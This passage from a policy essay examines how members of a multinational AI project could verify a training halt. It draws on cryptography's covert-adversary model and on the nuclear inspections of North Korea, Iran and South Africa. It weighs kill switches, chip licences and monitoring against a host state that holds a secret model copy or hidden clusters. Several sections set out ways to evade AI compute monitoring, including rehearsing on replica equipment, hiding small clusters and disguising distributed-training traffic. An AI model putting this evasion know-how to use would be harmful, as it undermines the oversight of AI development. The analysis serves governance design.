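Cryptographers have a model for participants who cheat only if they expect to get away with it. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, studied protocols that let several parties compute a joint result from their private data. Earlier work had mostly assumed either semi-honest attackers, who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages, or malicious attackers, who do whatever they like. Protection against malicious attackers was slow and resource-intensive, and Aumann and Lindell thought that many real participants fell between the two types. They expected to find these "covert adversaries" in business, politics and diplomacy, where participants may be dishonest but cannot risk the embarrassment of being caught.

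A protocol in Aumann and Lindell's model has a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If an attacker's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability p, the honest parties detect it with probability at least ε × p. Aumann and Lindell tie detection to p because some attackers cheat only occasionally, and someone who cheats in one run out of a hundred cannot be caught in half of all runs.

One of their protocols achieves this with spot checks. One party prepares ℓ scrambled versions of the same computation, and the other opens all but one to check that they are correct. The protocol also splits each secret input bit into m random pieces to block another way of cheating. The deterrence factor is

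ε = (1 − 1/ℓ) × (1 − 2^(1−m))

With ℓ and m both at 3, ε is one half. With both at 10, it is about nine tenths.

The members could check encrypted checkpoints in a similar way. The host would hand over the last ten, and the members would open nine at random inside an enclave and keep the tenth unopened. If the host had filled one file with random data, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the members kept that file. The checkpoint they kept might be slightly older than the latest one, losing a few hours of training. This method would detect false checkpoints but not a hidden copy, which the host wouldn't hand over, so the members would have to notice the copying itself.

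Aumann and Lindell also consider what a cheater gets to keep. In their weaker definitions, an attacker can learn the other parties' secrets even if it is caught, but in the strongest, an attacker that is caught learns nothing. They compare this to robbing a bank, where the threat of arrest deters less if the robber can keep the money. If the members could take the copy away when they detected it, the host would make one only if (1 − d) × G > d × P. With G at $10 billion and d at 50%, a penalty of $10 billion would be enough, compared with $20 billion if the host keeps the copy.

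The host would probably still have a copy even after being caught, because inspectors who find one drive cannot show that there is no second. A penalty smaller than G, the host's gain from the copy, therefore never deters the host, even if detection is certain.

Cankaya uses the covert-adversary model to argue that inspectors can combine several imperfect checks, because a host that wants to stay hidden has to evade all of them. If network taps, door searches and staff interviews each had an independent 30% chance of revealing a copy, together they would have a 66% chance. But Cankaya also notes that a host can rehearse in secret on a replica of the inspectors' equipment and use only the evasion methods that worked. The members should therefore assume that the real chance of detection is lower than their own tests suggest.

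None of this deters a host that seizes the site openly, because it has already accepted the penalty. The taps and seals would still warn the other members and give them time to respond.

### North Korea, 1994 to 2003

North Korea hid one part of its nuclear programme and openly restarted another. It had a small reactor at Yongbyon that could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, and a reprocessing plant that separated the plutonium from the used fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, began inspections in 1992.

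According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the inspectors soon found that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match the waste from making it, which suggested that it had more. North Korea refused to let them into two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that prevented them from reconstructing the reactor's history. The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* (2003) estimated that North Korea might have made an extra 5 to 10 kilograms of plutonium in the early 1990s, enough for one or two weapons, and reported that nobody outside the country knew where it was.

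This question was still open when the freeze began. In the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised the United States to freeze the reactor, the reprocessing plant and two larger reactors still under construction, and eventually to dismantle them. In return, it would receive fuel oil and two modern power reactors. About 8,000 used fuel rods from the small reactor went into canisters in a cooling pool, under IAEA seals. According to the Los Angeles Times (2002), cameras monitored the pool around the clock, and two inspectors lived at the site.

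The seals and cameras monitored the rods but could not account for any plutonium from before the freeze. In 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to check North Korea's original declaration, but North Korea never agreed to discuss the work. Similarly, if a host copied a model before the halt, the other members could guard the official checkpoint perfectly for eight years without learning anything about the copy.

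The freeze ended after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb. Nikitin (2009) says in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, a report for the US Congress, that North Korean officials reportedly admitted to the programme in October 2002 and then denied it. The consortium that supplied the oil stopped deliveries from December. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras.

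The IAEA wanted time to decide which equipment had to stay, and North Korea did not wait. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002) gives the sequence:

- On 21 December, North Korea cut most of the seals at the reactor and interfered with the cameras.
- On 22 December, it cut all the seals at the pool that held the fuel rods.
- On 23 and 24 December, it removed the seals at the fuel factory and the reprocessing plant. It told inspectors that the reactor would restart within one to two months.
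- On 27 December, it ordered the inspectors to leave. The last two were due to go on 31 December.

North Korea announced on 6 February 2003 that the reactor was running, 56 days after its letter to the IAEA. On 27 February the IAEA said that satellite images showed signs of activity but that it could not verify a restart without inspectors, according to UN News' *IAEA deplores alleged restart of nuclear facility in DPR of Korea* (2003). Commercial satellite pictures confirmed activity in March. North Korea later said that it had reprocessed all 8,000 rods by the end of June 2003. Nikitin estimates that this would have produced 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, perhaps enough for four to six weapons, though nobody outside North Korea knows how much it separated.

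The other countries stopped the oil after discovering what they believed was covert cheating. North Korea then had less reason to keep the rest of the agreement, and gave the lost oil as its reason for lifting the freeze. If the members of an AI project respond to a secret copy by expelling the host at once, they may likewise provoke the open restart they wanted to prevent. They could instead withdraw the host's benefits in stages, so that it always has some left to lose.

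### Disablement and restart, 2007 to 2009

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. In February 2007 it agreed with the United States, South Korea, Japan, China and Russia to shut down Yongbyon again. This time, besides accepting seals, it agreed to disable the plant by removing or damaging parts to make a restart slower. It shut down the reactor in July 2007 and destroyed the cooling tower in June 2008. By March 2009 it had removed about 6,100 of the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods, according to *Pyongyang Removed 75% of Spent Fuel Rods* (Jung, 2009).

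North Korea launched a rocket on 5 April 2009, and the UN Security Council condemned it. On 14 April North Korea ended all cooperation with the inspectors, who removed their seals the next day and left on 16 April, as the IAEA (2009) reported. On 25 April North Korea announced that it had begun reprocessing the rods, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 27 April, 2009* (2009).

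| Facility | What had stopped it | North Korea ended the arrangement | Work resumed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reactor | Freeze under seals, 1994 | 12 December 2002 | 6 February 2003 | 56 days |
| Reprocessing plant | Shutdown and disablement from 2007 | 14 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 11 days |
| Small reactor | Disablement and loss of its cooling tower | 14 April 2009 | No sign of rebuilding by December 2009 | At least eight months |
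| Two larger reactors | Halt in construction, 1994 | 12 December 2002 | No construction by December 2009 | At least seven years |

Seals delayed North Korea by weeks at most, while physical damage and decay delayed it much longer. The dates when it resumed work come from its own announcements, and it had reasons to look ready, but the pattern is plausible. The two larger reactors were years from completion when construction stopped, and visitors in January 2004 saw corroded metal and cracked concrete at the one in Yongbyon.

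Removing the fuel during disablement made the reactor harder to restart, but it also left rods containing plutonium ready for reprocessing. Jung reported an estimate that reprocessing would take three to four months, and North Korea said it had finished by the end of August. Nikitin estimates that this produced 7 to 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one warhead. Members of an AI project would create a similar problem if they saved a final complete checkpoint in order to lock it, because a model spread over thousands of chips would become a single file. The program should therefore encrypt each piece on the chips before it reaches a drive.

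Destroying a reactor's cooling tower can delay a restart by months while leaving the rest of the reactor intact. A model has no comparable part that members could destroy. Erasing the optimizer state comes closest, but it would delay the host by only a few days.

### Iran's spare tubes

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to disable the heavy-water reactor it was building at Arak, which could have produced plutonium. It had to remove the calandria, the central vessel whose tubes hold the fuel, and fill it with concrete. According to Mosaic's *An Iranian Official Flaunts Violations of the Nuclear Deal* (2019), an IAEA report of 16 January 2016 confirmed that Iran had removed the calandria and that it had been "rendered inoperable".

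Three years later, on 22 January 2019, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy agency, said on state television that Iran had bought a second set of tubes. According to a translation by MEMRI, an American organisation that monitors Middle Eastern media, he said he had told no one else in Iran except the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. He explained that Iran expected the Western countries to break their promises. The Tower, an American outlet critical of the deal, quotes him as saying that Iran agreed to pour the concrete and did not tell the negotiators about the other tubes. According to Iran Watch's *Nuclear Chief Says Iran Hid Information About Heavy Water Reactor* (2019), Salehi said the purchase would allow Iran to "quickly revert to the previous position".

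If his account is true, Iran bought spare tubes before it disabled the calandria, as insurance against cheating by the other side, and hardly anyone knew. A host that kept a secret copy of a model would be doing the same thing. The inspectors correctly reported that Iran had disabled the calandria, but they had no reason to report on the spare tubes, which nobody had declared.

Salehi had a reason to exaggerate how easily Iran could restore the reactor, because he was defending himself against hardliners who accused him of ruining it. Even with the tubes, Iran would still have needed a vessel to put them in. He also stressed that the concrete went into the calandria that Iran had removed and not into the reactor pit, where it would have made the site unusable. At the time, Iran was building a replacement vessel of a different design.

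He revealed the tubes when doing so carried little risk, because the United States had already left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, the main penalty Iran could have feared. Iran then used its ability to restart as a bargaining tool, threatening in May 2019 to resume construction at Arak unless the remaining parties provided relief on oil sales and banking within 60 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Announces Countermoves on Nuclear Deal* (2019). A host with a secret copy could make the same kind of threat more credibly, because a finished copy requires no construction.

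### How inspectors checked South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six devices from uranium it had enriched in a pilot plant near Pretoria, and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them only in March 1993. IAEA inspectors had not watched the dismantling, so they had to work out afterwards what South Africa had done.

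The inspectors did this mainly by using the enrichment plant's old operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced, then comparing this with the amount South Africa declared. An early calculation seemed to show a discrepancy, but after more work on the records they concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made. They also visited former weapons sites, interviewed people who had worked on the programme and watched workers make two underground test shafts unusable.

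The same method had produced the opposite result in North Korea, where the plutonium and the waste did not match. Accounting works because making nuclear material leaves physical traces that are hard for a government to alter consistently. But it needs cooperation. South Africa wanted the inspectors to believe it and gave them access and records, while North Korea turned them away from the waste sites. In a report for the website 38 North, John Carlson calls North Korea's willingness to declare all of its enrichment and reprocessing facilities a basic threshold for trust and writes that any agreement without it would probably be short-lived.

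South Africa also destroyed the design documents for its weapons. The uranium accounts could not show whether anyone had kept a set of drawings. This is the closest parallel to an AI project in the nuclear record, because model weights are also information.

### Where the comparison fails

Copying a model is much faster than making plutonium. North Korea needed months to reprocess its fuel rods, in a plant whose location was publicly known. A host could copy a checkpoint in minutes and keep it on a few drives in a safe. The drives give off no heat or radiation and need no maintenance.

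Accounting does not reveal a secret copy either, because copying a file leaves nothing missing. The members would need to be watching when the copy was made to have evidence of it.

Sealing North Korea's fuel rods was more useful than sealing a checkpoint would be. There was only one set of rods, so North Korea could not use the plutonium in them as long as the seals held. A host with a secret copy of a checkpoint could still use it after the official one was locked. Frozen nuclear facilities also deteriorate, and the concrete at Yongbyon cracked. A stored checkpoint would stay intact and lose value only as training methods improved.

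Encryption protects an AI project's checkpoint better than the IAEA's seals protected North Korea's fuel rods. North Korea cut the seals in a single day, and the rods were as useful as before. A host that seized an encrypted checkpoint could not read it without key shares from five other custodians, and it would know this before it tried. Stronger protection therefore makes a planned restart depend more on a copy that the host made before the halt.

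## If the host has a copy, can control over chips still prevent a restart?

Control over chips can delay a host that has a secret copy, but it can't stop the host permanently. The copy contains the results of 80 days of training, but finishing the run still takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks. The members could switch off the data centre, install chips that stop working unless the custodians renew a licence, or monitor the chips for signs of training. Switching off the data centre and monitoring the chips are possible now, but both depend on access to a site that the host controls. Licensed chips might delay the host for longer after a seizure, but nobody makes them yet. None of these measures would keep the host from running the unfinished model, which takes only a few chips.

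### Why a copy still needs a large cluster

The example project's last 20 days of training take two million GPU-days on 100,000 GPUs. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) studied how large a cluster must be for outsiders to notice it. They measure a cluster's size as the number of NVIDIA H100 GPUs with the same computing power. The table assumes that the project's GPUs are H100s and that training methods do not improve.

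| GPUs the host can use | Time to finish from a day-80 copy | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 40 days | Satellites can detect it |
| 10,000 | 200 days | Satellites can mostly detect it, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | 5.5 years | Its cooling units look like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 55 years | It fits in a 12-metre container |

The visibility estimates rest mainly on one test with satellite images. A program found every data centre that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, but missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one near 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

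### Switching off the data centre

The simplest kill switch cuts the power or the network connections of a whole site. Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of data-centre controls, including such switches, as "high". Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable fallback when other controls fail, because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from one point.

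However, they assume that each government carries out its own controls correctly, and do not examine how rival countries would check this. In a multinational project, the host government itself might want the power back on. It could send electricians to bypass the switch, which would probably take days. A kill switch is therefore more useful against a company or an insider than against a government that has seized the building.

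Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has a stricter rule. If inspectors cannot establish that chips are doing only permitted work, the owner must power them off, and inspectors or an approved monitoring system must continually verify that they stay off. Barnett calls this a last resort because the owner loses the income from running existing models. If the host expelled the inspectors, the other members would know on the first day and have almost all of the host's 40 days to respond.

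### Chips that stop without a licence

A chip licence works like a key lease, but it stops the chip instead of locking a file. The chip has an allowance that runs down as it computes, and when the allowance runs out the chip stops unless the custodians have signed a renewal. As with a key lease, cutting the cable would not help the host. The licence applies to any program, so it would also stop a host that trains from a secret copy, which a key lease cannot do.

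*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of controlling chips. One design, by flexHEG's lead author, spreads thousands of small circuits over the chip, each controlling a part the chip needs. Each circuit has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design, from RAND, would slow an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its normal speed. The host's 50,000 GPUs would then do the work of 500, and finishing the run would take 11 years.

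The table compares Ansari's ratings with those that Barnett and colleagues published in 2025.

| Measure | Barnett and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of data centres | High | Deployable now |
| Kill switches at the data centre | High | Not rated |
| Recognising training from outside measurements | High | Deployable now if the owner cooperates; near-term if not |
| Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Medium | Not rated |
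| Chips that stop without a licence | Low | Requires research and development |
| Training that starts only if several governments sign | Not rated | Speculative |

Ansari uses "requires research and development" for a design that is technically plausible but has no working prototype. His ratings are not independent of the earlier ones, because he cites Barnett and colleagues for some of them. He reports an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that chips with these controls would take another four years to become widespread.

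Adding a device to existing chips might be quicker. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it. Seventeen months later, Ansari still rated flexHEG as needing research and development.

### Telling training from other work

The members may want to keep using the chips during a halt, for example to run models they consider safe. Inspectors would then have to distinguish this work from training. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. But the owners of the chips measured were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against owners who are.

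Scher and Thiergart doubt that measuring power use would work against a state, and see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors could let groups of 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but give each group only a slow link to the outside. The link would be fast enough for the text that a model reads and writes, but too slow for the gradients that a large training run exchanges between groups. Inspectors could probably set this up with minor changes to existing equipment and without reading the owner's code.

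Inspectors could also have the owner declare what each chip did, then rerun a sample of the work to check. If they could account for 95% of the time on the host's 50,000 GPUs, the host could hide the work of 2,500 GPUs in the remaining 5%, enough to finish the run in 800 days. If they could account for 99%, finishing it would take 11 years. But the reruns need a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

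Scher also co-wrote the paper that rates outside monitoring "high", but that rating does not cover whether a state could fool the equipment. In August 2026, Barnett wrote that chip monitoring still had to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations and withstand attacks by states. Monitoring would also end if the host expelled the inspectors, so it is mainly useful for detecting a secret restart.

### What a host can do with time

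A host that holds the chips can wait, replace the parts that block their use, or get other chips. Today's chip security does not protect against physical attack. Ansari cites RAND's finding that keeping controls secure on chips in an adversary's possession needs more research.

Ansari considers it economically implausible that even a highly capable state would alter thousands of chips one by one. He worries more about a state tampering with the design or manufacture of a whole production run, which would give every chip the same hidden weakness. In MacAskill's plan, the most likely host is the United States, where NVIDIA designs its chips.

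The delay depends on how quickly the host can make chips usable again. If it unlocks u chips a day and uses each one immediately, it completes u × T²/2 GPU-days of work in T days. Finishing the remaining work W therefore takes

T = √(2W/u)

If finishing the run takes two million GPU-days, a host that unlocks 100 chips a day would finish in 200 days, and one that unlocks 10 a day would need about 21 months. Nobody knows a realistic unlocking rate, because the chips do not exist yet. But the host would get faster with practice, so locking the chips would only delay it.

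Waiting also helps a host that has only a small hidden cluster. Without a copy, a host with 10,000 GPUs would need 1,000 days to start over at the time of the halt. After two years of progress at the slowest published rate, the same cluster could do it in 111 days. The size of cluster that inspectors have to find therefore shrinks every year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail before the other controls do.

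The host's easiest option may be to get chips from elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, a research institute, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traces 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that investigators could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. The host in the example needs 50,000 chips, about 0.25% of the world's total.

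Barnett notes that most AI chips are in American data centres, so an American government could requisition them from its own companies and would not have to look for hidden ones. Controls that cover only the project's chips might therefore stop a host such as the Netherlands but would hardly slow the United States. To be effective there, a licence would have to cover the country's commercial chips too, and MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept kill switches even on the project's data centres.

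### Disabling, removing or destroying the chips

The members could disable the host's chips in a way that they can undo, move the chips to another country, or destroy them. The table assumes a price of $40,000 per GPU.

| Measure | Cost if the alarm was false | What the host needs for a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Power off under inspection | Lost use during the halt | Control of the power supply |
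| Let the licences lapse | Lost use during the halt | A way to unlock the chips, or other chips |
| Move 50,000 GPUs abroad | Transport and reinstallation | Other chips |
| Destroy 50,000 GPUs | $2 billion and the wait for new ones | Other chips |

Reversible measures suit the first weeks of a halt, when the members do not yet know whether the alarm was justified. A host is also more likely to agree to such measures in advance. If the halt lasts, moving the chips abroad hinders the host as much as destroying them would, and it preserves the chips' value. But the receiving country then becomes better able to restart the run, so the members should divide the chips among several countries.

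The members have to move chips out while the host still cooperates, because they cannot collect them after a seizure. They can leave the host about 5,500 GPUs if they want it to need at least a year to finish training from a day-80 copy. This limit fails if the host can add commercial chips, and the members would have to lower it as training methods improve.

Destroying chips is less final than destroying weights because the members can buy new chips. The host could also try to buy some, but other countries have some control over the supply. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory they need, and that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean and ASML is Dutch. Both countries are founders in MacAskill's plan and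 could help block new supplies, but they could not block the use of chips already in the host's territory.

### When the licence system fails

A licence system can also stop lawful work by accident. If the custodians' servers fail, or an attacker blocks them, the licences run out and the chips stop. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question for any system in which several governments must approve a training run.

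If renewals fail 0.064% of the time, as in the key-lease example, daily renewals would have a 50% chance of causing at least one accidental stop over a three-year halt, and weekly renewals about a 10% chance. A software fault shared by all the servers could stop every chip at once.

As with key leases, longer licences prevent most such accidents but give a hostile host more time. A 30-day licence could cover 30 of the 40 days the host needs. If the halt came on day 95, the host would need only 10 more days, which even a two-week licence could cover. The custodians therefore need shorter licences as a run nears its end.

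They could also let the licences expire on different days. If the expiry dates of 50,000 GPUs are spread evenly over a month, a host that seizes them gets an average of 15 days of use per chip, and it cannot gain more by waiting to seize them until after a renewal. A one-day failure of the servers would stop only about one chip in 30.

An attacker could issue false licences by stealing the signing keys of six custodians. But any four custodians could block a renewal, and this power grows with the number of chips the system covers. If it covered all commercial chips in the United States, four small countries could shut down much of the world's AI industry. Ansari expects many states to find it unacceptable for anyone to have such leverage over them. Extending licences to chips outside the project would make them more effective against an American host, but it would also make a failure more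 damaging and American consent less likely.

### Running the model takes only a few chips

Chip controls work better against training a model than against running one, which takes only a few GPUs. A host with a copy from day 80 could run the unfinished model in one room, even if the members had disabled or removed every large cluster in the country.

The host could also improve the model without finishing the run. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model for particular tasks, usually takes less than 1% of the computation of the main training. For a run of 80 days on 100,000 GPUs, 1% is 80,000 GPU-days, which a cluster of 1,000 GPUs could complete in 80 days. Outsiders would struggle to identify a cluster of that size. Giving the model more time to work on each answer can raise its abilities further without any training.

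Limiting the host to chips that can run models but cannot train them efficiently would not help here, since the host wants to run the model. Barnett concludes that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, which may be prohibitively difficult.

The members would therefore get more from chip controls if they halted early. A halt on day 20 would leave the host with a much weaker model and 160 days of training to do on its half of the chips. But the members may not see any dangerous abilities that early.

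### Training on many small clusters

The host could also try to finish the run on clusters that are each too small to attract attention. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how large companies can train a model by linking their own data centres, and how volunteers can do so by pooling their computers over the internet. Both approaches depend on methods that let groups of chips exchange far less data than usual.

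The largest public training runs over the internet are still small. In *Covenant-72B* (March 2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues described what they called the largest yet. The table's last column estimates each run's computation using a common rule of thumb, six operations per weight for each token. For comparison, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban runs above 10^24 operations.

| Model | Weights | Tokens | Computers | Operations |
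|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to about 14 machines with eight H100s each | 0.6 × 10^23 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Not given by Lidin and colleagues | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 over 40 days, mostly with consumer GPUs | 0.3 × 10^23 |

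Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023. Covenant-72B's participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then exchanged compressed updates over ordinary internet connections for 70 seconds, so their GPUs were busy about 94.5% of the time.

If each participant had only the minimum of eight GPUs, at most 160 GPUs would have worked on the model at once. With 160 GPUs, finishing the example run would take 34 years. To finish in 40 days, the host would need about 50 hidden sites with 1,000 GPUs each, and nobody has publicly trained a model with a trillion weights across sites like this.

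Each participant in Covenant-72B also had a complete copy of the model. For the example model, the weights and optimizer state would fill the memory of more than 60 B200s. Barnett mentions a proposal to limit the total memory of any cluster that inspectors do not monitor, which would rule out unmonitored sites of that size. Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, avoids the need for a full copy at each site by dividing the model among the participants. According to *Agora* (2026), the Pluralis run was 63% as efficient as a data centre with H100s. If the same efficiency held for a trillion weights, 50,000 scattered GPUs would need 63 days instead of 40.

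A slow outside link would still hinder this kind of training on monitored chips. Lidin and colleagues' method sends about one value for every 64 weights, at 14 bits per value, so one update to a trillion-weight model is 219 gigabits. A link of one megabit per second could carry about 30,000 tokens of text a second but would need two and a half days to send that update. This speed limit works only while inspectors can check the cables, and it does not apply to sites they have not found.

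A government that restarts openly has little reason to use hidden sites, but it might link several known ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a single run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Together they would use 10 gigawatts, about a thousand times the power of a 10,000-GPU cluster. Microsoft, Google and others are already building linked data centres that each use about a gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Removing the chips from the project's own building would achieve little if the host could link a few commercial sites.

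Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of a secret distributed run. This might expose a group of volunteers or a company. But a host government can tell its own internet providers what to report, so the other members would have to rely on their intelligence services. Ansari adds that the participants could probably disguise the traffic because they exchange data rarely, only about once every 38 minutes in INTELLECT-1.
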